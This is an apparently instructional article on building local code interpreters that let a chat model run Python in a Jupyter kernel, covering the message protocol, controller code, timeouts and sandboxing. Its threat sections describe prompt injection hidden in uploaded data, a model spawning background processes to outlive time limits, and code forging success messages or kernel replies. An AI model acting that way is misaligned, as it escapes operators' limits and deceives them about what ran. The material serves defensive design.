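# Local code interpreters: letting a chat model run Python in a Jupyter kernel, and containing the code it writes

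## What a code interpreter does and where the danger comes from

A code interpreter is a system in which a chat model writes code, a program runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which can then write more code or answer the user. The chat model is a large language model trained for conversation, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The code is usually Python, a language common in data analysis. OpenAI popularised such systems in 2023 with a ChatGPT feature called Code Interpreter, and independent developers soon wrote versions that run on a user's own computer. Many of these use Jupyter, an open-source project for running code piece by piece in documents called notebooks.

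A language model on its own only produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, the announcement that introduced the feature, points out that this text can contain useful instructions but that another process has to follow them. A code interpreter supplies that process. Instead of guessing the sum of fifty thousand rows, the model can write a line of Python that adds them up.

### One request from start to finish

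Suppose a user uploads a table, `sales.csv`, and asks for a chart of revenue by month. The file goes into a folder that the executed code can read. The controller, a program between the model and the place where code runs, then sends the model the user's message and a description of the available tools, which are functions the model can request by name. E2B's *Build AI data analyst with sandboxed code execution using TypeScript and GPT-4o*, a tutorial from a sandbox provider, defines a typical tool called `execute_python`, which requires a string of code as input. According to its description, the tool runs one notebook cell and returns the result, any printed output and any error.

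The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the tool and contains the code. Nothing has run yet. A sensible first call just looks at the data, since the column names may not have come up in the conversation:

```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
sales.head()
```

The controller forwards this to the kernel, the separate process that runs code for Jupyter and keeps its variables between runs. (It has nothing to do with the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system.) Controller and kernel exchange messages in a protocol that Jupyter defines. The kernel returns the first five rows, the controller adds them to the conversation, and the model writes a second call:

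```python
sales.groupby("month")["revenue"].sum().plot()
```

This one fails. The loading step read the revenue column as text because entries such as "1,204.50" contain commas, so the plotting code gives an error that there are no numbers to plot. The controller returns the error to the model like any other output. The model's third call removes the commas, converts the column to numbers and draws the chart. The kernel sends back an image, the controller displays it, and the model adds a sentence or two of explanation.

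Failed attempts like this are routine, and each retry produces more code that no human wrote. *Local-Code-Interpreter* (MrGreyfun, 2023) documents an early open imitation of OpenAI's tool. In its main example, the user asks for a linear regression, the generated code fails, and the model inspects the data and fixes the code. In a discussion recorded for Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, the developer Simon Willison described watching OpenAI's version take four or five tries to reach a working solution.

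The second call could use the variable `sales` without loading the file again because execution is stateful, meaning that variables and imports survive from one run to the next. E2B's example sets `x` to 1 in one run and adds 1 to it in the next, which gives 2. Under stateless execution, each run starts afresh, so the second run would stop with an error because `x` would not exist.

So far the request has involved a model, a controller and a kernel. The remaining part is the sandbox, meaning any arrangement that restricts what the executed code can read, change or reach. The computer on which the kernel and its sandbox run is the host. Two kinds of sandbox come up constantly:

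- A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network. It shares the host's Linux kernel with everything else on the machine. Docker is the best-known software for making containers.
- A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. A microVM is a small one that starts quickly; it has its own Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate it from the host.

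All four parts are visible in ChatGPT. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that ChatGPT starts a Docker container running Debian Linux when a conversation needs to run code. A small web server in the container receives files and code from OpenAI's servers and has a Jupyter kernel execute the code. Part of the controller therefore sits inside the sandbox with the code it handles.

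### OpenAI's tool and the imitations

OpenAI announced Code Interpreter on March 23, 2023 and released it to all its roughly two million paying ChatGPT subscribers over July 6 to 8, according to Latent Space. The tool came with more than 330 Python libraries and accepted uploads of up to 100 MB. Each session lasted as long as the chat, up to a time limit. OpenAI called proper sandboxing the primary consideration in connecting a model to a programming language. It limited each session's resources and blocked the executed code from accessing the internet, conceding that this made the tool less useful.

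Developers who couldn't get access in the spring, or who disliked the restrictions, built their own. One who had permission to write ChatGPT plugins but no access to Code Interpreter made *Codesherpa*, which ran in a Docker container on a local machine. Another wanted the feature for a chat bot and found that the existing Python tool in LangChain, a popular library for building on language models, lost its variables after every run and could not handle files. Shroominic's *Code Interpreter API* describes the solution, which was to start a small Jupyter kernel on the user's device. Local code interpreters still use this basic design.

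Open Interpreter, the best known of the imitations, ran code directly on the user's computer. In an early release, its developers listed their objections to OpenAI's version: no internet access, a limited set of packages, the 100 MB ceiling, a 120-second limit on running time, and the loss of all state when the environment shut down. Their program removed all these restrictions, most of which were also safety measures. It replaced them with a prompt asking the user to approve each piece of code, and with advice to consider a more isolated environment for anyone who switched the prompt off. Pozo Ramos, in *Open Interpreter*, describes a later version, from November 2026, as an offshoot of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with built-in sandboxing on macOS, Linux and Windows. That version still has an option to remove both the sandbox and the approval prompts, meant only for throwaway environments.

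According to Latent Space in July 2023, most of the early clones had flopped because their models were not as good as OpenAI's at writing and debugging code on their own. This is less of an obstacle now, and Open Interpreter specifically targets cheap models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

OpenAI still offers the hosted tool, and developers can now also build it into their own software. The current documentation, OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, says the code runs in a "container" but describes this as a fully sandboxed virtual machine, so it uses the word more loosely than the definition above. The developer picks 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB of memory. After 20 minutes without use the container expires, and its files and variables are permanently lost. Egress, the network traffic that leaves a sandbox, is off by default, and customers can open it only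 to an allowlist of permitted destinations. OpenAI's newer hosted sandbox for agents allows outbound traffic unless the developer or a saved template restricts it. Even within one company's products, a reader can't tell from the word "sandbox" whether the code can reach the internet. Breuss, in *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, notes that Anthropic and Google sell equivalent hosted tools.

### Why people host one themselves, and what they take on

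Privacy is one reason to run the code locally, and MrGreyfun advertised that less data travels over the internet this way. The benefit is smaller if the model is remote, because the file stays on the user's machine but the controller sends the model anything the code prints. In the sales example, that included the first five rows of the table. With MrGreyfun's program, those rows would go to OpenAI. Keeping all the data on the premises requires an open-weight model running on the same hardware or at least the same network.

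Cost is a weak reason to run the interpreter locally, at least for small jobs. In OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, a 20-minute container session costs $0.03 with 1 GB of memory and $1.92 with 64 GB. Eight hours of continuous use would therefore cost between $0.72 and about $46, depending on memory, plus the model's own charges. Running locally can save real money for someone who needs a lot of memory every day and already owns the machine, but not for someone charting sales tables.

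The strongest practical reason to run the interpreter locally is probably control over the environment. OpenAI recommends a self-hosted sandbox to customers who need their own system image or computing hardware, or access to a private network. Shroominic gave the example of generating images with a model that needs a dedicated graphics processor. The same reason applies to a company whose analysis depends on an in-house Python package or a database that can't be reached from outside.

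Whoever hosts the interpreter also takes over the work of containing it. For its shell tool, which lets a model run terminal commands, OpenAI supports both hosted and local execution, and its instructions for the local kind amount to a job description. The operator should:

- inspect each command before it runs, and require approval for anything destructive or anything that touches sensitive data;
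- run approved commands in a sandbox with explicit limits on files, network, memory and time;
- enforce a timeout of their own even when the model suggests one;
- keep logs of commands and outcomes.

A Jupyter kernel doesn't provide any of this automatically, and software built for model-written code may not either. One example is smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python. Hugging Face's 2025 guide to the library, *Secure code execution*, warns that it runs generated code in the user's own environment by default.

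### Running arbitrary code is the intended function

In most software, a flaw that lets an outsider run code of their choosing is among the most serious, and engineers try to find and fix it. They can't remove this ability from a code interpreter, because its purpose is to run code that nobody has seen before.

Jupyter requires a secret token from anyone who connects to its server, because anyone with access to the server can run arbitrary code. It does little to restrict that code afterwards. According to Jupyter's documentation, code that a user decides to execute in a notebook is trusted and "should be allowed to do anything". This rule is reasonable for analysts running their own code, but it fits badly when a chat model wrote the code and the user only asked for a chart.

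One response is to have the user read the code before it runs, as Open Interpreter did. This helps only if the user can read Python and does so, but many of the people drawn to these tools can't. The business professor Ethan Mollick, one of the most prominent early enthusiasts, doesn't know Python, according to Latent Space. Even a competent programmer, after twenty harmless snippets, will probably approve the next one without reading it closely.

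Another response is to filter the code. Hugging Face wrote its own restricted Python executor, which rejects imports that are not on an allowlist and operations it doesn't define, and stops after a set number of steps. The company reports no damage from its use, but warns that the executor is not completely secure because code can use a permitted image library to fill a disk with pictures. Hugging Face concludes that the only secure way to run model-written code is to isolate it from the local environment, though it adds that no solution is completely safe.

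The question then becomes what any code could reach once it runs, rather than whether a given piece of code is bad. Can it read files outside the upload folder? Are there passwords or access keys in its environment? Can it open a network connection, use up the host's memory, or see another user's session? An operator can answer these questions before the model writes any code.

### Four sources of harmful code

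It still matters why harmful code appears, because some defences work against one cause and do nothing against another.

The most ordinary cause is a mistake by the model. For example, when asked to clean up temporary files after drawing the chart, it might write a delete command whose pattern also matches the original sales table. Hugging Face rates the risk that a model will write dangerous commands by mistake as low, though not hypothetical. Better models make such mistakes less often, but they also run more code with less supervision, so the total number of mistakes may not fall.

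The danger can also come from a hostile user, in which case the model may be doing exactly what it was asked to do. For example, a visitor to a public chatbot might ask it to run code that searches the host for other customers' files. Anyone who offers an interpreter to the public has to consider this risk. Someone running one alone on a laptop can mostly ignore it, provided that nobody else can connect to the kernel.

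In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. A cell far down the sales table might contain an instruction to send the whole table to an outside address, and the model writes the code to do it. The attacker is a third party who doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to get the model to read a file or web page. Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim.

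Lastly, a model can pursue its task by means that nobody wanted. For example, a model told to finish a calculation that keeps hitting the time limit might start a background process that keeps running after the limit expires. This differs from a mistake because the code works as written and may even complete the task. OpenAI made roughly this distinction in 2023 when it warned of "mistaken or misaligned actions".

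Other sources classify the risks slightly differently. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, a safety report on an agent that uses a web browser, lists prompt injection, mistakes that are hard to reverse, and harmful tasks requested by the user, but has no separate entry for unwanted means. Hugging Face adds a tampered model, one altered to produce harmful code, and considers this extremely unlikely with well-known models from a trusted provider. For the person running the sandbox, a tampered model poses much the same threat as a hostile user, except that the threat is present in every session.

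A server password keeps out hostile strangers but doesn't protect against injected text in a file that a legitimate user uploads. Training a model to resist injected text doesn't stop it from mistyping a file name. The sandbox is the only defence that applies in all four cases, because its limits don't depend on why the code was written.

But a sandbox does not protect everyone equally. A good one protects the host and its other users, who are outside it, from deletion, snooping and exhausted memory. The user's own data has to be inside for the code to draw the chart, so code in a perfectly isolated kernel can still destroy or corrupt the sales table. The code can also harm people with no connection to the system, by attacking or flooding their servers if egress is open. Even with the network shut, files leave the sandbox when the user downloads them. Park showed that a single injected instruction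 could leave a background process running in ChatGPT's sandbox that altered the links in documents a user had uploaded. The process ended with the session, which could last several hours, but by then the user might have emailed the altered documents to colleagues.

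## Building a minimal interpreter on a Jupyter kernel

The smallest working code interpreter consists of a chat model, about fifty lines of Python and two open-source packages from the Jupyter project. One package, `ipykernel`, contains the kernel that runs Python code. The other, `jupyter_client`, starts kernels and exchanges messages with them, so the controller can be an ordinary Python program that imports it. A single command installs both, along with pandas, a library for working with tables:

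```
pip install jupyter_client ipykernel pandas
```

This version has no sandbox. The kernel runs as a normal process under the user's account, so the model's code can delete any file the user can. That is fine for learning how the parts fit together on a spare machine or inside a throwaway container, but not on a laptop with anything valuable on it.

### Five channels between controller and kernel

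When `jupyter_client` starts a kernel, it passes the kernel a connection file, which contains a network address, five port numbers and a secret key. In Jupyter's example the address is 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The library picks new random ports for each kernel. Every port carries one channel, and Jupyter specifies what travels on it:

- **Shell.** The controller sends requests, mainly code to run, and the kernel answers each one with a reply.
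- **IOPub.** The kernel broadcasts whatever the code produces (printed text, results, charts, errors) and announces whether it is busy or idle.
- **stdin.** Here the kernel makes the requests. If the code calls Python's `input()`, the kernel asks the controller for a line of typed text.
- **Control.** This works like the shell channel but has its own connection, so a request to shut down doesn't have to wait behind code that is still running.
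- **Heartbeat.** The controller sends a few bytes and the kernel echoes them, which shows that the kernel is still there.

Jupyter separates the shell and IOPub channels because several notebook windows can share one kernel, and all of them need to show the same output. A controller that is the kernel's only client doesn't need this separation, but it still has to read both channels.

### From request to idle

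All messages have the same layout. The header holds a unique ID and the message type, and the content holds the message body. The parent header is a copy of the header of the message that caused this one. A message can also carry metadata and binary attachments.

To run code, the controller sends an `execute_request` on the shell channel. Its content is the code plus a few switches. One of these, `silent`, must stay off, because a silent run broadcasts no output. The kernel then goes through a fixed sequence:

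1. It publishes the status `busy` on IOPub.
2. It repeats the code on IOPub in an `execute_input` message, with a run number.
3. It publishes output as the code produces it. Printed text comes as `stream`, charts as `display_data`, the value of the last line as `execute_result`, and an exception as `error`.
4. It sends an `execute_reply` on the shell channel, with the status `ok` or `error`.
5. It publishes the status `idle` on IOPub.

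The controller should keep reading output until the kernel's `idle` message arrives, rather than stopping at the reply. The reply and the output use separate connections, so the reply can arrive before output that the kernel sent earlier. A controller that stops at the reply will sometimes return nothing for code that printed something, depending on the load on the machine. The `idle` message follows the output on IOPub, so once it arrives, the output has arrived too. The controller should still read the reply to find out whether the code succeeded.

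The kernel publishes `busy` and `idle` around every request, including requests that run no code. To find the `idle` that marks the end of its own request, the controller has to compare the ID in each message's parent header with the ID of that request and skip messages that don't match. A script posted to Jupyter's forum, in *How to send and receive messages from kernel in Python?*, leaves out this check and stops at the first `idle` it receives. According to the post, expected output sometimes goes missing. The script asks the kernel for unrelated information just before sending the code, so the `idle` for that first request probably ended the loop too early.

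If the code starts a background thread and returns, the thread can keep printing after the kernel sends `idle`, and Jupyter doesn't define how to handle this output. Depending on the version and settings of `ipykernel`, the late text either carries the old request's ID, in which case a strict controller drops it, or appears in the output of the next run. The simplest fix is to tell the model to make its code wait for any threads to finish before the run ends.

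### The controller's loop

The first part of the controller starts a kernel and collects output:

```python
import os, time
from queue import Empty
from jupyter_client.manager import start_new_kernel

km, kc = start_new_kernel(cwd="work", env={"PATH": os.environ["PATH"]})

def collect(msg_id, seconds, outputs):
    deadline = time.monotonic() + seconds
    while time.monotonic() < deadline:
        try:
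            msg = kc.get_iopub_msg(timeout=1)
        except Empty:
            if not km.is_alive():
                return "dead"
            continue
        if msg["parent_header"].get("msg_id") != msg_id:
            continue                      # belongs to another request
        kind, content = msg["msg_type"], msg["content"]
        if kind == "status" and content["execution_state"] == "idle":
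            return "idle"
        if kind in ("stream", "execute_result", "display_data", "error"):
            outputs.append((kind, content))
    return "timeout"
```

`start_new_kernel` returns a manager that controls the kernel process and a client that exchanges messages with it. The `cwd` setting makes the existing folder `work` the kernel's working directory. By default, the kernel inherits the controller's environment variables, which often include the access key for the model provider. The `env` setting in this version, which is for Linux and macOS, passes on only the variable that Python needs to find other programs.

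The second part sends code and decides what to do if the run doesn't end normally:

```python
def run(code, seconds=30):
    outputs = []
    msg_id = kc.execute(code, allow_stdin=False)
    end = collect(msg_id, seconds, outputs)
    if end == "timeout":
        km.interrupt_kernel()
        if collect(msg_id, 5, outputs) == "idle":
            return outputs, "interrupted"
    if end != "idle":
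        km.restart_kernel(now=True)
        kc.wait_for_ready(timeout=60)
        return outputs, "restarted"
    while True:
        reply = kc.get_shell_msg(timeout=5)
        if reply["parent_header"].get("msg_id") == msg_id:
            return outputs, reply["content"]["status"]
```

The last part connects this to the model. It is pseudocode, since the names differ between model providers:

```python
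conversation = [instructions, user_request]
for step in range(20):
    answer = ask_model(conversation, tools=[python_tool])
    conversation.append(answer)
    if not answer.tool_calls:
        break                             # the answer for the user
    for call in answer.tool_calls:
        outputs, state = run(call.code)
        conversation.append(tool_result(call.id, to_text(outputs, state)))
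```

The 20-step limit is arbitrary, but there should be some limit, because a model that can't fix its code may retry indefinitely, and each retry costs money.

`allow_stdin` has to be false because nobody is there to type input. If it is true and the code calls `input()`, the kernel requests text on the stdin channel and waits. The loop above never reads that channel, so the run would hang until the timeout. With the setting off, `input()` fails immediately, and the model can read the error and put the value directly in the code. Turning it off is also safer, because the code chooses the prompt's text and can mark it as a password request. If a controller passed prompts on to the user, an attacker could use injected instructions to ask for a password.

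`jupyter_client` has a function for all this, `execute_interactive`, which also checks the parent header, stops at `idle` and then fetches the reply. Its defaults suit a person at a terminal. In the source code of version 8.6.3, it allows stdin by default and answers a request for input by calling `input()` in the controller, which blocks both the loop and its timeout. The function also times out only when no message is waiting, so code that publishes messages fast enough can postpone the timeout. When the function does time out, it raises an error in the controller but leaves the code running in the kernel, so the next request waits behind code that may never finish.

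### Three runs on one table

Suppose the folder contains `orders.csv`, with the columns `Order`, `Region` and `Amount` and four rows of data. The user asks for the total amount in each region. In the first run, the model loads the table and checks only its size:

```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
orders.shape
```

The model gets back `(4, 3)`, meaning four rows and three columns. It then guesses the column names from the user's wording:

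```python
orders.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

The file has `Region` with a capital letter, so pandas raises a `KeyError`, Python's error for a name that isn't in a collection. The kernel publishes this message, shown here without its less interesting fields:

```python
{
  "header":        {"msg_id": "k17", "msg_type": "error"},
  "parent_header": {"msg_id": "a2", "msg_type": "execute_request"},
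  "content": {
    "ename": "KeyError",
    "evalue": "'region'",
    "traceback": ["...", "...", "KeyError: 'region'"]
  }
}
```

The ID `a2` in the parent header belongs to the second request, so the controller knows where the error came from. It shortens the traceback, the list of function calls that led to the error, and returns this text to the model:

```
Cell In[2], line 1
----> 1 orders.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
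[calls inside pandas removed]
KeyError: 'region'
```

The third run puts all the column names in lower case, removes stray spaces and repeats the calculation:

```python
orders.columns = orders.columns.str.strip().str.lower()
orders.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

This time the model receives the totals:

```
region
East     200
North    170
South     80
Name: amount, dtype: int64
```

The third run can use `orders` straight away because a failed run doesn't erase what earlier runs created. This saves almost no time with four rows, but it saves two minutes per repair if the file takes that long to load. Leftover variables also cause errors, however, and here the table in memory now has different column names from the file on disk.

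These are all the messages in the three runs, from top to bottom in the order in which the kernel handles them:

| Channel | Message | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | `execute_request` | ID `a1` | ID `a2` | ID `a3` |
| IOPub | `status` | busy | busy | busy |
| IOPub | `execute_input` | run number 1 | run number 2 | run number 3 |
| IOPub | output | `execute_result` with the size | `error` with the traceback | `execute_result` with the totals |
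| Shell | `execute_reply` | ok | error | ok |
| IOPub | `status` | idle | idle | idle |

### When a run doesn't finish

Thirty seconds is a common default for the time limit. f5xc-salesdemos' *Python Tool and IPython Runtime* documents a coding agent that runs Python in Jupyter kernels with the same default and lets the model choose any limit from 1 to 600 seconds. The 600-second cap matters because without it the model could in effect switch the limit off.

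When a run reaches the time limit, the controller should first interrupt the kernel. On Linux and macOS, this normally sends the process the same signal as pressing Ctrl-C in a terminal. Python then raises a `KeyboardInterrupt` at whatever line it has reached, and the kernel reports it like any other error. The variables survive, but they may be only partly updated. For example, if the interrupt arrives while a loop is correcting rows in a table, only some of the rows will be corrected. The controller should therefore tell the model that the run stopped early, not just that there was an error.

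Interrupts don't always work. A library written in C may not check for the signal until a long calculation ends, and Python code can catch the exception and carry on, sometimes by accident through a bare `except:`. The controller above therefore restarts the kernel if `idle` doesn't arrive within five seconds. With `now=True`, Jupyter kills the old process immediately; otherwise, the kernel gets one second to clean up. In an ordinary shutdown, the manager first sends an interrupt and a shutdown request, then a termination signal halfway through the waiting period, and finally a signal the process can't ignore.

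The new kernel starts with an empty memory, and the model has no way of knowing this unless the controller tells it. As far as the conversation shows, `orders` still exists. The returned text should therefore be explicit:

```
The run passed the 30-second limit and did not respond to an interrupt.
The kernel restarted. All variables and imports are gone.
Files in the working folder remain. Load the data again before continuing.
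```

Without such a message, the next run usually fails with a `NameError`, which wastes one step but does little damage. A worse case is code that contains a check such as "if the results list doesn't exist, create an empty one", because it runs without an error and reports an analysis of an empty list.

A kernel can also die in the middle of a run, most often because the operating system kills it for using too much memory. A dead kernel publishes neither `error` nor `idle`, so a controller that only waits for messages would wait until the time limit and report a timeout. The model would then look for slow code instead of large data. To avoid this, the loop above checks with the manager whether the kernel is alive whenever a second passes without a message. A manager that started the kernel can check whether the process still exists. A client connected to a kernel it didn't start has to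 rely on the heartbeat, and in version 8.6.3 a client with no heartbeat channel assumes that the kernel is alive. A steady heartbeat is little evidence of progress, because `ipykernel` answers it from a separate thread while the main one may be stuck in an endless loop.

Some setups restart dead kernels automatically. Jupyter provides a restarter that can notify the controller when it restarts a kernel and when it gives up. A controller that ignores these notifications has the same problem of variables disappearing without warning. The controller can also detect a restart from the message headers, because each kernel process puts its own session ID in them, so a changed ID means a new process. f5xc-salesdemos allows one automatic restart and treats another crash as a failure, which seems sensible, since code that ran out of memory once will probably do it again.

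### Turning output into text the model can use

The kernel formats its messages for a person reading a notebook, and much of their content is useless to a model or takes up many tokens. In tracebacks, for example, `ipykernel` inserts ANSI colour codes, which the controller should strip out, and an error inside a large library can add dozens of lines of that library's source. The model mostly needs the line of its own code that led to the error and the final error message. It occasionally needs the rest, so it makes sense to save the full traceback to a file and give the model the path.

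Charts need separate handling. The same `display_data` message can hold several versions of one output, such as a PNG image and a line of plain text. The default handler in `jupyter_client` writes only the plain text, so a chart arrives as something like `<Figure size 640x480 with 1 Axes>`. The image comes encoded as text, and pasting a 30,000-byte PNG into the conversation in that form would add 40,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and that providers charge for), without letting the model see the chart. The controller should decode the image, show it to the user and, if the model accepts images, attach it as one. Datalayer's *Jupyter MCP Server*, a ready-made controller that gives models access to notebooks, also returns each image as an object separate from the text. If the model can't read images, a note such as "The chart was displayed to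 the user" is enough.

Long output is the most common problem. pandas abbreviates a large table when it is the last line of a run, but a loop that prints every row does not. Suppose the code prints 50,000 rows of 24 characters each:

- 50,000 × 24 = 1,200,000 characters
- at 4 characters per token, the usual rule of thumb for English: 300,000 tokens
- at 2.5 characters per token, which is more realistic for columns of numbers: 480,000 tokens

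A limit of 8,000 characters reduces the output to between 2,000 and 3,200 tokens. The saving grows with the conversation, because the controller sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Over ten more calls, the shortened output adds 20,000 to 32,000 tokens in total, while the uncut version would add 3 to 4.8 million.

The controller should keep the beginning and the end and cut the middle, since column names tend to come first and errors last. It should also state how much it removed:

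```python
def shorten(text, limit=8000):
    if len(text) <= limit:
        return text
    half = limit // 2
    cut = len(text) - 2 * half
    return f"{text[:half]}\n[{cut} characters removed]\n{text[-half:]}"
```

If a model isn't told that output was shortened, it may count the visible rows and report the wrong number. f5xc-salesdemos marks shortened results and keeps the full text in storage, where the model can retrieve it. Code that produces no output, such as the assignment `x = 1`, also needs a note, because "The code ran without output" is clearer to a model than an empty result.

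The `collect` function above stores all output until the run finishes, so code that prints continuously for 30 seconds can fill the controller's memory, even if the output is shortened afterward. Limiting the kernel's memory won't prevent this because the controller is a separate process. A version for real use should count characters as they arrive and stop storing them after a few megabytes.

### A direct connection or a server in between

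So far the controller has connected directly to the kernel, but it can also connect through a server. Jupyter Server is the program behind the notebook interface in the browser, and Jupyter Kernel Gateway provides access to kernels without that interface. Either one starts the kernel, communicates with it over the five channels, and exposes everything through a single port.

The controller creates, interrupts and deletes kernels with HTTP requests. For messages, it opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send at any time. According to Jupyter's *WebSocket kernel wire protocols*, the server merges the separate channels into this one connection and adds the channel's name to each message. Parent headers, `busy` and `idle` work as before, and the controller must still wait for both the reply and `idle`.

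| | Direct connection | Jupyter Server or Kernel Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Ports | five per kernel, random by default | one for the server |
| Starting a kernel | `start_new_kernel()` | `POST /api/kernels` |
| Messages | ZeroMQ, a messaging library | WebSocket at `/api/kernels/<id>/channels` |
| Secret | signing key in the connection file | access token |
| Controller's language | easiest in Python | any with HTTP and WebSocket |

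The direct connection is simpler when the controller and the kernel run side by side, because it has one fewer program that can fail or be misconfigured. When the kernel runs in a container, a server is usually easier because the operator has to open only one port, whose number is known in advance. ms-enclave's *Notebook Sandbox (Stateful Kernel)*, for example, runs a Kernel Gateway in a Docker container. Each sandbox gets one kernel and one port, so a second user needs a second container on another port.

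Because the controller needs the WebSocket, ms-enclave forces the container's network setting on, even if the operator asked for no network. With Docker's usual settings, a container that accepts connections can also make them, so an operator who wants to block outbound connections has to do so separately.

A server also lets code keep running after the conversation ends, which Datalayer advertise for long computations. This is convenient when a model trains something overnight, but closing the chat window doesn't stop the code, so the controller has to interrupt or delete the kernel explicitly. f5xc-salesdemos, who run one shared gateway for all sessions on a machine, remove kernels after five idle minutes and keep at most four.

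### What the key and the token protect

Both kinds of connection rely on a secret to stop strangers from running code. For the direct connection it is the key in the connection file. The sender of each message computes a signature from the key and the message:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, header + parent header + metadata + content)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose result nobody can compute without the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Jupyter makes the connection file accessible only to the current user, and describes the signature as a way to stop other users of the system from sending code to the kernel. An empty key turns the check off.

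Signing proves who sent a message but doesn't hide its content. Kernel traffic is unencrypted by default, and Jupyter's *Transport security for kernels* warns that any process on the host that can reach the ports can read it, including all output. Version 8.9 of `jupyter_client` added optional encryption. The setting `auto` encrypts traffic for kernels that declare support, and `required` prevents any others from starting. According to Jupyter, version 8.9.1 fixes restarting with encryption switched on, so a controller that restarts encrypted kernels should use that version or later.

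When a server sits between the controller and the kernel, the controller authenticates by sending the server's access token with its requests, instead of using the kernel's key. In ms-enclave's sandbox, the token is optional and not set by default. The server's address is 127.0.0.1, so other computers can't reach it, but without a token any program or user on the host can run code in the container. There's no good reason to leave the token out, since setting it takes one line.

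Both secrets keep strangers out, but they don't protect against code already running in the kernel. That code can read the signing key from the kernel's memory, where the kernel keeps it to sign its own messages, or from the connection file, which belongs to the account the code runs under. Encryption doesn't help, because its keys are in the same file. Model-written code can therefore forge messages that pass every check, such as a result that no calculation produced or the status `ok` for a run that failed. If several kernels share an account, code in one can also read the others' connection files and send them code. Sessions that should be isolated from each other need at least separate accounts, and preferably separate containers.

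Code can also produce misleading output without the key, for example by printing "4 rows checked, no errors" without checking anything. Because the kernel keeps state between runs, code in the first run can replace a pandas function with a version that gives different answers in the fifth. A model that has followed injected instructions might do such things deliberately, and a careless model can print a success message after an `except:` that suppressed the error.

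For this reason, the kernel's output isn't trustworthy evidence of what ran. Neither is the `execute_input` message, which repeats the code but also comes from the kernel. The controller should log each piece of code somewhere the kernel can't reach before sending it. This log reliably shows what the controller submitted, but not everything that ran, since the submitted code may have assembled or downloaded more code. To check whether `orders.csv` is intact, the operator has to compare it with a copy that was never inside the sandbox.

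## gpt-oss: a model trained with a persistent Python session

Keeping variables alive between runs is only useful if the model writes code that relies on them. Whether it does depends on its training and on how the prompt describes the tool. OpenAI published unusual detail about both for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, while gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion and runs in 16 GB of memory. Neither is among the best open models any more, but few newer ones have such a well-documented Python tool.

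OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training both models with a Python tool that runs code in a "stateful Jupyter notebook environment". The models also learned to browse the web, call developer-defined functions, and work without tools when the prompt includes none.

### What the prompt promises

gpt-oss reads and writes conversations in a text format called Harmony. Each message has a header and some content, with special markers between them. The header gives the author's role and sometimes a recipient and a channel. The `analysis` channel carries the model's reasoning, `commentary` carries most calls to developers' functions, and `final` carries the answer for the user. OpenAI warns that the models don't work correctly without Harmony. Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, applies the format automatically, and OpenAI offers a library,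 `openai-harmony`, to developers who build their own setup.

The description of the Python tool goes into the system message, which outranks all others. In OpenAI's standard wording, it tells the model that:

- the code runs in a stateful Jupyter session;
- the tool returns the output or times out after 120 seconds;
- the folder `/mnt/data` can store the user's files;
- internet access is unknown;
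- the user won't see the code, so the tool is for internal reasoning and not for plots, tables or files meant for the user.

Harmony doesn't check whether the description is accurate. The minimal interpreter built above has a 30-second limit and a folder called `work`, so its operator would have to change either the interpreter or the description so that they match.

The last item fits badly with data analysis, where the user often wants a plot, a table or a file. An operator could define a separate function for output the user should see, since gpt-oss can also call functions. The model still couldn't check how a chart looks, because it only handles text.

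### A call to Python and its result

Suppose a user asks for the total of `payments.csv`, not counting repeated rows. The model first writes a line of reasoning and then this code:

```python
import pandas as pd
payments = pd.read_csv("payments.csv").drop_duplicates()
print(len(payments))
```

In Harmony, the reasoning, the call and the result are separate messages:

| | Reasoning | Call | Result |
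|---|---|---|---|
| Author | assistant | assistant | tool named `python` |
| Recipient | none | `python` | `assistant` |
| Channel | `analysis` | `analysis` | `analysis` |
| Content | "Remove repeated rows, then add up the amounts." | the code above | `3` |
| Closing marker | end of message | tool call | end of message |

The tool-call marker tells the software running the model to stop generating text, so that the controller can run the code. With the `run` function from the minimal interpreter, answering the call takes only a few lines:

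```python
from openai_harmony import Author, Message, Role

def answer_call(call):
    outputs, state = run(call.content[0].text, seconds=120)
    author = Author.new(Role.TOOL, "python")
    return (Message.from_author_and_content(author, to_text(outputs, state))
            .with_channel(call.channel)
            .with_recipient("assistant"))
```

The controller should recognise a Python call by its recipient, not its channel, because the model occasionally sends such calls on `commentary`. The recipient can also appear in two places in the header, which is a good reason to use OpenAI's parser instead of writing one.

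When parsing fails, a tool call can be mistaken for the final answer. A developer reported on the LangChain forum, in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, that questions needing about five or more tool calls sometimes ended early. The model had produced another tool call, but the surrounding software treated its raw text as the final answer. The post doesn't establish the cause. A controller can at least check an answer for Harmony markers before showing it.

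Harmony also ranks tool output below all other roles when instructions conflict, so if the code prints a cell containing injected instructions, the model should follow the user instead. But this is learned behaviour and can fail, so it doesn't replace a sandbox.

### When the variables no longer exist

According to the README in OpenAI's code repository, the models trained with a stateful Python tool because this makes it easier to run code between stretches of reasoning. The repository's reference version of the tool is stateless, so it comes with its own description, which replaces the standard one.

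One line of code determines which description the model gets. `with_tools(python_tool.tool_config)` inserts the stateless version, and `with_python()` inserts the standard one. The README's sample code presents these lines as alternatives but leaves both active. If a developer copies the sample unchanged, both lines run, and the second, `with_python()`, probably overrides the first because both describe a tool called `python`. The prompt would then describe a persistent session that the tool doesn't provide.

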